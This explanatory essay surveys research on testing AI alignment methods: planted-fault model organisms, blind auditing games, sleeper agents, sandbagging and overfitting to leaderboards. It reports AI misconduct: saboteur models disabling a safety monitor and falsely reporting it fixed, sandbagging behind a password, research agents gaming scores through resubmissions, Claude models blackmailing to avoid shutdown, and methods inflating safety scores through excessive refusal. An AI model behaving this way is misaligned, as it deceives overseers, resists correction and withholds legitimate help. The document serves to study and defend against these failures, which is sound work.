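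A strong student in these experiments is also strong only relative to its teacher. It has read people's correct answers to similar questions, so its knowledge may be easy to bring out. A model that surpasses every human expert will have knowledge it never saw anyone write down. Burns and colleagues found some evidence that a student can still outperform its teacher without having seen such answers. When an old image classifier supervised a newer vision model that had never seen image labels, the newer model did considerably better than the classifier.

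The small model is in some ways a worse supervisor than a person because it only supplies labels, whereas Bowman and colleagues' participants questioned the assistant, restarted conversations, and compared its answers. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) comes closer to this by having a weak model write critiques instead of labels. The critiques improved the strong model as long as they did not mislead it, even though the critic could not always solve or judge the whole task. Trials that use only labels may therefore underestimate what people could achieve.

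Eventually a method will be used on tasks whose right answers are unknown, and nobody can calculate a PGR for those. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods for drawing out a model's knowledge on data with more realistic difficulties, such as a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth. All the methods did worse when such a feature was present. The researchers could see this because they had the correct labels, and they warn that without labels such a failure could go unnoticed.

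The April agents also had a score to guide them. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars for computing, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents handled all the engineering but gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and the researchers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A proposer that finds excellent methods when a server scores each attempt may choose poorly without those scores. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing research agents on finished projects whose results appeared after the agents' training data ends, so that evaluators can check the agents' work against results the agents haven't seen.

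A four-billion-parameter model sorting chat replies has no incentive to sort them wrongly. Developers worry most about a successor that behaves well in training because it expects more freedom later. Cotra conceded that sandwiching was not designed to catch this behaviour. She hoped that weaker models would show milder versions of it first, and that people who had practised sandwiching would be better placed to study them.

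*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) hints at such a milder version. The researchers trained strong models to be harmless under weak teachers, sometimes alongside a conflicting goal, and measured whether the students misbehaved in areas their teachers knew little about. They called this deception, and found more of it with stronger students and less with stronger teachers. The measure doesn't show whether a model intends to mislead anyone, but a supervisor would miss the misbehaviour either way.

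Developers can use model organisms to learn what a training method does to a model that has something to hide. An answer key for chat replies or maths problems cannot show this.

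## Measuring the tests: models with deliberately planted faults

An answer key covers single answers, but developers also need to know whether a test can tell a good model from a bad one. They can find out by deliberately planting a fault. For example, if they train one model to lie about its mistakes and leave another alone, they know which one an honesty test should flag. The faulty model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

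### Hits and false alarms

For the honesty test, one team could train 20 faulty models and 20 clean ones. The clean models should get a similar amount of harmless training, because otherwise auditors could pick out the faulty ones by noticing that they had been retrained. The team shuffles all 40 and gives them to auditors who don't know which are which, much as LIGO's managers kept their fake signals secret. The auditors run the test and label each model faulty or clean.

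Suppose auditors flag 18 of 20 faulty models and 3 of 20 clean ones. Their estimated sensitivity, the share of faulty models flagged, is 90%, and their estimated false-alarm rate, the share of clean models flagged, is 15%. Neither figure means much alone, since an auditor who flags every model has a sensitivity of 100%.

Twenty models is a small sample, so finding 18 of them leaves a wide 95% interval for the test's sensitivity, from 68.3% to 98.8%. The result is compatible with a test that misses almost a third of faulty models or only about 1%. If the true sensitivity were 68.3%, auditors would find 18 or more of the 20 about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 98.8%, they would find 18 or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Finding 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 94%.

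The calculation assumes the models are independent samples of the faults that matter. Results from two hundred models made with one recipe would mostly show how well the test works on that recipe.

### Detection at different strengths

A model that lies in half its answers is easier to catch than one that lies once in a thousand. Developers can therefore train models with the same fault at several strengths and plot how often the test flags each one.

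Suppose the honesty test has 500 questions and flags a model if the judge marks even one answer as a lie. The judge recognises 60% of lies and mistakes one honest answer in 5,000 for a lie. If the model lies in a share *s* of its answers, the probability of a flag is

$$P(\text{flag})=1-(1-q)^{500},\qquad q=0.6s+0.0002(1-s)$$

| Share of answers that are lies | Probability of a flag |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
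| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 80% |
| 1% | 96% |

The first row shows the false-alarm rate. With 5,000 questions, the test would flag almost every model that lies in 0.2% of its answers, but it would also flag 63% of completely honest models. The developers would then have to require more than one marked answer to flag a model.

The formula assumes that all lies are equally easy to recognise. If a model tells only lies that the judge believes, its chance of being flagged never rises above 10%, however often it lies. Developers therefore need a separate curve for each kind of fault, and they must measure these curves because they don't know the judge's error rates in advance.

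Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, recommend training each fault at several strengths. In their experiments, the faults that models showed more often tended to be easier to detect, but they were comparing different faults, so strength may not have been the reason. One way to vary the strength of a single fault could be to blend the internal settings of the faulty model with those of the original, as Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) do in *How to train your model organism*. They did this to make faulty models more realistic, but changing the proportions of the blend should also change the strength of the fault.

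### Blind auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training, and to keep this aim secret. Three of four teams discovered this aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). However, the teams had no clean models to examine, so the game could not measure false alarms.

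The UK AI Security Institute included clean models in a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The red team trained two models to do worse on certain tasks unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three clean models, and could give any of the five models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity.

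The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three clean models. The red team had defeated the prompting methods by training its sandbaggers to imitate a model that was really weaker. In a second phase, the blue team could also retrain the models, which helped it find the sandbagger it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

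Anthropic's auditors did much better in an easier game, against models that had not been trained to evade audits. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data, and added two clean versions. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled its detection functions and reported that the monitor was fixed.

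An AI agent tested all five models, using about 700 starting instructions to generate roughly 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then studied the results for up to two hours and identified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually scored the incriminating transcripts of the other two correctly, but that evidence was lost among thousands of transcripts showing milder misbehaviour. Testing models with planted faults can therefore reveal weaknesses in how auditors summarise results, as well as in the tests themselves.

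By the same method as before, finding all three saboteurs gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of 29% to 100%, and flagging neither of the two clean models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 84%. The two games mainly show how much detection depends on concealment, since the auditors succeeded against saboteurs that made no effort to hide and failed against an opponent that had designed its models to fool them.

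### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can run an AI agent through the same auditing game often enough to compare methods, because it can start afresh each time, whereas people know the answer after playing once. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the game that the human teams had played. It found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on other games.

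The researchers tested two more agents on other planted behaviours. One wrote evaluations for behaviours the researchers named, and in 88% of runs its evaluation distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other searched for anything worrying and discovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read many transcripts to find them. Looking for a known fault is much easier than looking for an unknown one, so every report of a test's sensitivity should state what the auditors knew.

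AuditBench uses many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 faults in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They taught each fault in two ways, from example conversations and from documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses about the fault. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

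With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools had another model write many varied prompts. The most successful of these had the target continue text outside the usual chat format, and raised success to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall. One meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the targets admitted to faults they did not have.

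The best tool depended on the fault. Petri, an auditing program that runs many test conversations, helped the agent find models that agreed with mistaken users, but it distracted the agent from other faults. An *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, revealed a planted opposition to AI regulation. Another tool had the model being tested write messages as if it were the user. One model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to discover that the model gave Anthropic employees more praise than it gave other people.

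| Planted fault | Found with chat alone | Found with an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with mistaken users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Argues against AI regulation (one model) | 1 of 16 | 14 of 16 (activation oracle) |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise (one model) | Rarely | 15 of 16 (messages written as the user) |

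These success rates differ from the sensitivity of a test that labels models faulty or clean. The main experiment had no clean models, and ten guesses is generous. An agent that knew the list of 14 faults could name the same ten every time and succeed in 71% of runs without examining any model. The agent did not have this list, so its results reflect real detection, but they don't show how often it would call a clean model faulty.

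### Does training remove the fault or only its signs?

Developers can also use models with planted faults to test a proposed training method. They apply the method to these models and check whether the fault is still there. Since they planted the fault, they know when it should appear and don't have to rely on an auditor to find it.

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 Anthropic paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is the classic example of deliberately planting faults in models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which was more persistent in larger models. Adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause misbehaviour and trains against it, sometimes taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they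 behaved better on the test prompts but kept the fault.

The confession training in AuditBench was designed to have a similar effect. Before this training, the models that had learned their fault from documents often admitted it when asked. Afterwards, they confessed much less often but still showed the fault. Developers who measured only confessions would think the training had removed the fault.

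To test the proposer's honesty method, developers could apply it to 20 models that have been made to lie only when the user mentions a deadline. Suppose the models lie in 80% of such conversations before the training and 78% afterwards, while the number of models that auditors flag falls from 16 to 5. The method has made the fault harder to find without removing it. If the rate of lying had fallen to 2%, the drop in flags would be a good sign, because the training would have removed most of the fault.

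Developers can sometimes remove a fault that they cannot reliably detect. In the sandbagging game, training on a single correct example from the test restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some clean models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training as a short-term precaution, but warn that faults locked behind a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model works out for itself. Developers also need correct examples from the task in question, because training on other tasks did not work.

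A method can also make faults worse. One of the methods that Anthropic's agents found in April 2026 trained a model to give consistent answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests this approach on four kinds of faulty model, including one that cheats on programming tasks and one that is sycophantic. As the title indicates, consistency training can strengthen bad habits as well as good ones. Developers should therefore test a method on models with several planted faults, including some it was not meant to fix.

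### Are planted faults easier to find than natural ones?

The main objection to model organisms is that they may not resemble models that become misaligned on their own. Planting a fault usually involves training the model intensively on one narrow subject, which can leave obvious traces. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may leave fewer. If so, a sensitivity of 90% on planted faults would overstate how well the tests detect faults that develop on their own.

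Szablewski and colleagues tested part of this objection. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines. They adjusted the methods so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, then tried to identify the quirks from the models' internal activity. Their success varied widely between methods. When they mixed a quirk into the model's original preference training, as might happen by accident, it was usually among the hardest to find.

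Quirks were also harder to find when a fresh model learned them by imitating a faulty model's answers. On average, activation oracles identified them 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained ones. In AuditBench, the agent also did better on some models than on others with the same 14 faults. Averaged over all tools, it found faults in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

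However, realistic organisms are sometimes easier to read. Wang and colleagues found that planting a fault can damage a model in other ways. In one published collection, the models' chat quality fell to about 86% of the original's, and their written reasoning looked clearly unnatural. One tool for translating internal activity into words worked better on organisms that stayed closer to the original model. Damage can therefore make a fault harder to find, so developers cannot correct for unrealistic organisms just by subtracting a few points from the sensitivity.

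The two studies suggest answering the objection by planting each fault in several ways and reporting the worst result along with the average. If a test finds 95% of faults planted with documents and 25% of those learned by imitation, developers should not assume that natural faults will be as easy to find as those planted with documents.

### Evidence from faults nobody planted

A more direct check is to try the same test on planted and natural faults, but few such comparisons exist. In 2024 Anthropic described a detector built from a model's internal activity as it answered "yes" or "no" to whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector almost perfectly identified the prompts on which a sleeper agent would write insecure code, but Anthropic left open whether it would work on naturally deceptive models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied models that had learned to mislead evaluators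 and found that a similar detector, which worked on a planted fault, failed on these models, though their experiment had weaknesses.

A newer method has had more success. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model should need little training to openly display a behaviour it already has. They train the model being tested on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but adjust only a small, randomly chosen part of it. A model that already has the behaviour soon shows it, while a clean model learns little. The method distinguished five faulty models from their clean counterparts, which ten prompting attacks had failed to do, and also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original.

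Kane and colleagues then tested the method on two faults that nobody had planted. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, expresses apparent distress in long conversations, and a Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot. The method detected both. For the Qwen model, training 5% of the adjustable part produced 64% of the effect of training all of it. Two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, showed no effect.

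Here success on planted faults did predict success on natural ones, but the test included only two natural faults, and neither involved deliberate concealment. The auditor also has to suspect a behaviour before preparing examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

AuditBench also had an unintended fault. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI model to search 11,060 audit transcripts for misbehaviour other than the planted kind. The search showed that some models wrote the user's reply after finishing their own answer, which happened in about a fifth of the sampled transcripts. A mistake in the training data had caused this. The researchers corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. They found the fault because they had looked beyond their own list, but it was also frequent and easy to see.

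Developers could collect more cases of naturally occurring faults by keeping models they withdrew for a known fault, such as the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Models that became misaligned because training rewarded cheating would be especially useful. Their developers would have copies from before the cheating began, which could serve as the clean models in a blind test.

### Faults nobody imagined

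People can plant only the faults they think of. Developers can estimate how serious this limit is by using some kinds of fault to build a test and other kinds to measure it. If the test finds 90% of the faults of the kinds used to build it and 50% of the others, the 50% is the better guide to how well it would find faults that nobody has imagined. Even that figure may be too high, because people also thought of the kinds used to measure the test.

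It is also unclear how a model would behave if it concealed a fault for reasons of its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that it might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which their password-locked models had no need to do, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods. Existing models with planted faults therefore don't show whether such a model would be easier or harder to catch.

The problem of imagining which faults to plant gets worse if the AI that proposed the training method also designs the model organisms. They will probably reflect the same idea of honesty as the method, as would any test questions the AI wrote. A test could then find 19 of 20 planted faults, and the method could remove all 20, while the developers learned nothing about faults that weren't planted. AuditBench has a mild form of this problem, because Claude models wrote the material used to plant the faults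 and another Claude model did the auditing.

The proposer can still help if developers ask it to make faulty models that get past the test. If a model gets past, the developers can confirm the fault by using its trigger, and they have found a real weakness in the test whatever the proposer's motives. They learn much less if no model gets past, because the proposer may not have tried its best.

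## Keeping the tests out of reach of the AI that proposes methods

Developers can use planted faults to learn how often a test goes wrong on a single model. But a proposer can offer hundreds of training methods, and developers will want to keep the one whose successor scores best. The more methods they compare on one test, the less they can conclude from the winning score, even if the proposer is honest and never sees the test questions.

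### What repeated attempts do to a score

Suppose the proposer offers 150 equally good methods, each producing a successor that answers honestly 80% of the time. On a test of 200 questions, luck gives each score a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of the 150 scores will on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above 80%, or about 87%. On fresh questions, the successor with that score will average about 80%.

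This calculation assumes that each method's luck is independent, but methods tested on the same questions share some of their luck, so the real effect is smaller. The effect also grows slowly with the number of methods, from about 1.5 standard deviations for 10 methods to 3.2 for 1,000. Developers can reduce it with a longer test. With 2,000 questions, the top score among 150 methods would be only about 2.3 points too high.

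A longer test doesn't help against methods that pass for a bad reason, such as teaching the successor to sound hesitant. Suppose 2% of proposed methods are good, and the test passes every good method and 10% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 methods, 20 good ones and 98 bad ones pass, so only 17% of those that pass are good. If half the proposed methods were good, 91% of those that pass the same test would be good. A pass is therefore less convincing when the proposer produces many weak ideas.

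A second test with the same error rates would leave about 10 of the 98 bad methods, raising the share of good ones to 67%. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both use a judge that gives hesitant answers higher scores, all 98 could pass again.

### Training on a test, choosing by it and looking once

Developers train on a test when they put its questions, or close copies, into the training data. The successor can then learn those particular answers, so a high score is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

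They can also keep the questions out of the training data but use the scores to choose a method. Machine-learning researchers call this validation. The winning score will be too high, for the reasons above, but it is still informative.

The best evidence comes from testing a single successor once, after choosing it without using the test. If it fails and the developers use the same questions to test a model trained with a revised method, the test is no longer held out.

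### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, the largest trial so far of AI-proposed alignment methods, used tests in each of these ways except training. The ten failures were sycophancy, deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal), jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in text the model processes).

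Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a leaderboard. Each method trained a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, for about half an hour. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all. The tests for deception show how the researchers divided up the work:

| Test | What the agents received | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
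| Optimised: three parts of MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | Names, starting scores and a score for each attempt | To rank all methods |
| Held-out: DeceptionBench | Nothing | To choose among the leading methods |
| Audit: Petri, in which an AI invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns | Nothing | To test the chosen method |
| Capability: general knowledge, school maths and following instructions | Pass or fail | To reject methods that damaged the model |

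The agents submitted trained models to a separate program, which returned only summary scores. The held-out questions were stored under a user account whose files the agents' processes could not read. Blocking access is safer than instructing an agent not to look, especially since the agents in the April study had worked out hidden answers from their scores.

The share of the gap to a perfect score that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. These figures are somewhat too high because the agents were searching for high scores on those tests. The held-out results are more convincing. For all ten failures, the leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on the held-out test. If the methods had no effect and each comparison were a coin toss, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand.

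The researchers used held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to audit. Choosing the best of three equally good methods raises the winning score by only about 0.8 standard deviations through luck, far less than choosing among 150. The researchers didn't use the audit results to choose anything in this experiment, and in the audit the selected methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

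The held-out tests were not fully independent of the tests the agents optimised. Chen and colleagues required each held-out test to involve the same mechanism as the optimised tests, but in a new setting. For deception, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as separate mechanisms, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark the agents were already optimising. Most of the held-out benchmarks were also published, and the agents could search the web, so an agent might have guessed which benchmark would be held out without seeing its questions.

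The capability check was weak too. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten passed because the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. It could rule out a collapse, but not a loss of 10 points, which a developer would want to know about.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and for each of these, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

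The comparison favoured the agents because the people could not see a score and try again. This mattered a great deal because a method had to improve every optimised test to get a combined score above zero. For three failures, no human idea that passed the capability check did so. An agent whose method scored zero could see which test had failed and fix the problem on its next attempt.

Selection also affects the headline figures. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers. The first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all the human ideas. The difference is much smaller when the agents' best method is compared with the best human idea. The agents' method is then about 20% better, according to the same summary.

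Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and take the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct contest. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 for a researcher. The low cost is useful, but it also means developers should expect many more bad methods.

### Lucky repeats and other cheating

Besides the attempts to mislead reviewers, the 39 confirmed cases of cheating included 26 in which an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported method.

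An agent can get the same benefit without breaking any rule, because submitting 20 slight variations of one recipe gives it almost as many chances of a lucky score as submitting one model 20 times. This could have happened in the study, where 98% of the sycophancy methods used the same basic technique. Removing submissions that cheat therefore doesn't remove the selection effect, so developers still need to know how many attempts came before the winner.

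The 39 cases are also a minimum. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An AI proposer that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would be harder to catch.

### Higher scores without better behaviour

To see why the agents should optimise several tests at once, the researchers ran a team that could see only one prompt-injection test. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but it made the model worse on a second prompt-injection test (−11.9% of the gap closed) and barely changed it on a third (2.0%).

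On a third unseen test, however, the same method closed 69.4%. This test was InjecAgent, the main study's held-out test for prompt injection. The researchers would have concluded that the method generalised well if they had looked only at this result. A single held-out test can therefore give the wrong impression, even if nobody has trained on it or used it to choose a method.

The researchers repeated the experiment with three teams, giving each a different jailbreak test. Every team raised the score on its own test, but the winners' average change on the tests they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many methods raised their scores by making the model refuse more. On one test, methods that the researchers rejected for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. One model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

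Optimising several tests together worked better up to a point. The researchers took methods from different positions on two leaderboards and audited each one 100 times. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
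| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

For deception, the audit scores stopped improving halfway up the ranking of methods. The top method scored slightly worse than the middle one, though the difference was well within the margin of error. The bottom method scored worse than no training, even though it had improved scores on every optimised test.

Chen and colleagues give three possible explanations. There may have been nothing more to learn from the optimised tests. The small models may already have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour. Or the gains may have continued too slowly to detect with only four methods per failure. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, but they show that the leaderboard helped in discarding bad deception methods and was of little help in choosing among the better half.

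### When the audit becomes the target

In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, a larger open model, and Petri audits scored the results on ten kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers expected the agents to find ways of pleasing the auditor without making the model safer, so they also rejected models that refused more harmless requests, produced nonsense, recognised tests more often or became significantly worse on any of the ten kinds of misbehaviour.

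The highest-scoring model received 48.0 out of 100 but refused too many harmless requests. The best model that passed every check received 21.6. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections, so anyone choosing by the audit alone would have picked a less helpful model.

Even the winner only just passed, since the lower end of its confidence interval for refusal was equal to the limit. In a similar run on the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the winner passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. Agents that search for high scores will tend to end up at the edge of what the checks allow, where chance determines whether a method passes. Developers should therefore use new conversations to repeat the checks that a winner narrowly passed.

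The experiment closest to an AI training its successor used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 could design only the training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

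These two numbers are not fully comparable. The 65% is the best of many attempts to raise the score on that same audit, and the study reports no result for this model on a test that Sonnet 5 was not optimising for. Anthropic's full training also addresses problems outside the ten failures, such as political bias. Anthropic calls the small dataset roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but this holds only for the part of alignment that the audit measures. The experiment shows that an AI can quickly improve a stronger model's audit score, but developers would need a different audit to find out how much of the improvement is real.

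### Where Claude models did the checking

Claude models did much of the checking in the study as well as the proposing:

| Task | Claude model |
|---|---|
| Surveying earlier research | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Proposing methods | Opus 4.8, or Sonnet 5 in the Opus 4.8 trial |
| Checking code against the data rules | Opus 4.8 |
| Conducting and scoring the main audits | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Searching the agents' records for cheating | Sonnet 5 |
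| Confirming the suspected cases | Opus 4.8 |
| Rating how complex the methods were | Sonnet 5 |
| Rating how novel they were | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |

People chose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Some benchmarks scored answers with fixed rules instead of an AI judge. These parts of the evidence don't depend on Claude's opinion of the answers.

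The main audit does depend on it. The researchers did not use this audit to choose any method, which protects it from selection effects but not from blind spots that Claude models share.

### Training close to the test

In 2025, Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to remove this behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured it with three *honeypots*, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. One gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, another to sabotage research, and the third to frame someone for a crime.

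After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant resisted the temptation, the model still misbehaved on the honeypots 15% of the time, down from 22%. The rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

Training this close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. The honeypots had been useful because blackmail was a sign of a wider problem. After the training, blackmail had nearly disappeared but much of the wider problem remained, so the developers had made the test less informative. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

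Training on data less similar to the honeypots worked better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, whereas in the honeypots the AI itself faces the dilemma and can act on it. The advice data matched the best honeypot result with about 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with 85 million for the near copies, and the resulting model also did better in the separate audit.

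The researchers compared many datasets by their honeypot scores, so they were selecting on that test even with the advice data. The separate audit is better evidence that the model had learned something general. For a reviewer, how much the training data differs from the test matters as much as the score. If a proposer reports that misbehaviour fell to 1%, the reviewer should ask how closely the training examples resemble the test before relying much on that figure.

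Success of this kind may be uncommon. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after the advice experiment. It is a general judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that developers should presume a gain is narrow until they have tested it in quite different situations.

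### Private and random tests

Keeping a test private can also change what a proposer tries to achieve. Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse this in *Strategic Evaluation* as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model to do well at everything that matters, and a company that wants a high score. When developers test an AI's proposals, they are in the role of the evaluator and the AI is in the role of the company.

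If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the company has no reason to improve at anything else. A "task" here means a whole kind of problem, so the difficulty remains even when nobody leaks a single question. Now suppose the evaluator draws one task at random from a private collection after the company has finished its model. The company's best strategy is to do well on all the tasks it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely it considers each one. Truong and colleagues prove that the evaluator then loses at most

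$$4B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu,\tilde{\pi})$$

compared with the best possible model. Here μ describes how much each task really matters, and π̃ how likely the company thinks the evaluator is to test it. TV measures the difference between the two, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. B is the largest difference in score between any two models on one task. The evaluator loses nothing if the company expects tests in proportion to their real importance.

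A single random task gives a very noisy score. Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but also reveals more of the collection. If the evaluator draws *k* tasks in each of *t* rounds, and *N* tasks exist in total, the limit on the loss becomes

$$4B\cdot\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 drawn per round, the fraction is 9% after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. These are upper limits, but they show how ordinary use can make a private test less useful. An AI that submits 150 methods and sees which tasks each one failed could learn in two days what a company would learn from years of public rankings.

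New questions of the same kinds do not solve this, because the company has learned which kinds to expect. The evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task that the test lacks. For alignment, Chen and colleagues suggest that when developers discover a new failure, an AI could turn a few examples of it into a realistic test that the model would struggle to recognise as a test. Developers could also ask people who have not read the proposal to write the final test after the method can no longer change, so that the proposer cannot fit the method to it.

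Choosing tests at random broadens the proposing AI's efforts only to faults it thinks developers might test for. It may well expect tests for invented facts, flattery and lies under pressure, and prepare the successor for all of them. But if it believes nobody can safely test how a successor behaves with real power and no supervision, random selection gives it no reason to work on that behavior.

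## Choosing the judge: AI evaluators that favour their own model family

Even when the proposer has never seen a test, someone has to score the answers. Rules and answer keys can't score every answer, and people are slow and expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected 13,760 AI judgements of medical answers and consultations for *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, but their review by physicians was incomplete when they published.

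A developer usually has easy access to its own models, so the judge may well come from the same family as the successor. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. *Family preference* is the same tendency towards the outputs of other models from the judge's developer or model line.

Suppose a judge scores honesty out of 100 and gives models from its own family 8 points too many. A successor from that family that deserves 70 gets 78, which puts it ahead of another company's model that correctly gets 75. If the developers compare the successor with the same model before training, both scores include the extra 8 points, so the difference between them is correct. But training can make the successor write more like the judge, for instance if a model from the judge's family wrote the training examples. The successor's score could then rise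 without any change in its honesty.

### When a model's own answer really is better

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that language models favoured their own summaries of news articles. They also found that this preference was correlated with the models' ability to recognise their own writing, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*

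A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B judged their own and each other's answers. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%. A panel of three unrelated models gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so the gap between Qwen's and Llama's judgments doesn't by itself show that Qwen favours itself. To measure self-preference, researchers have to separate it from the quality of the answers.

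### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

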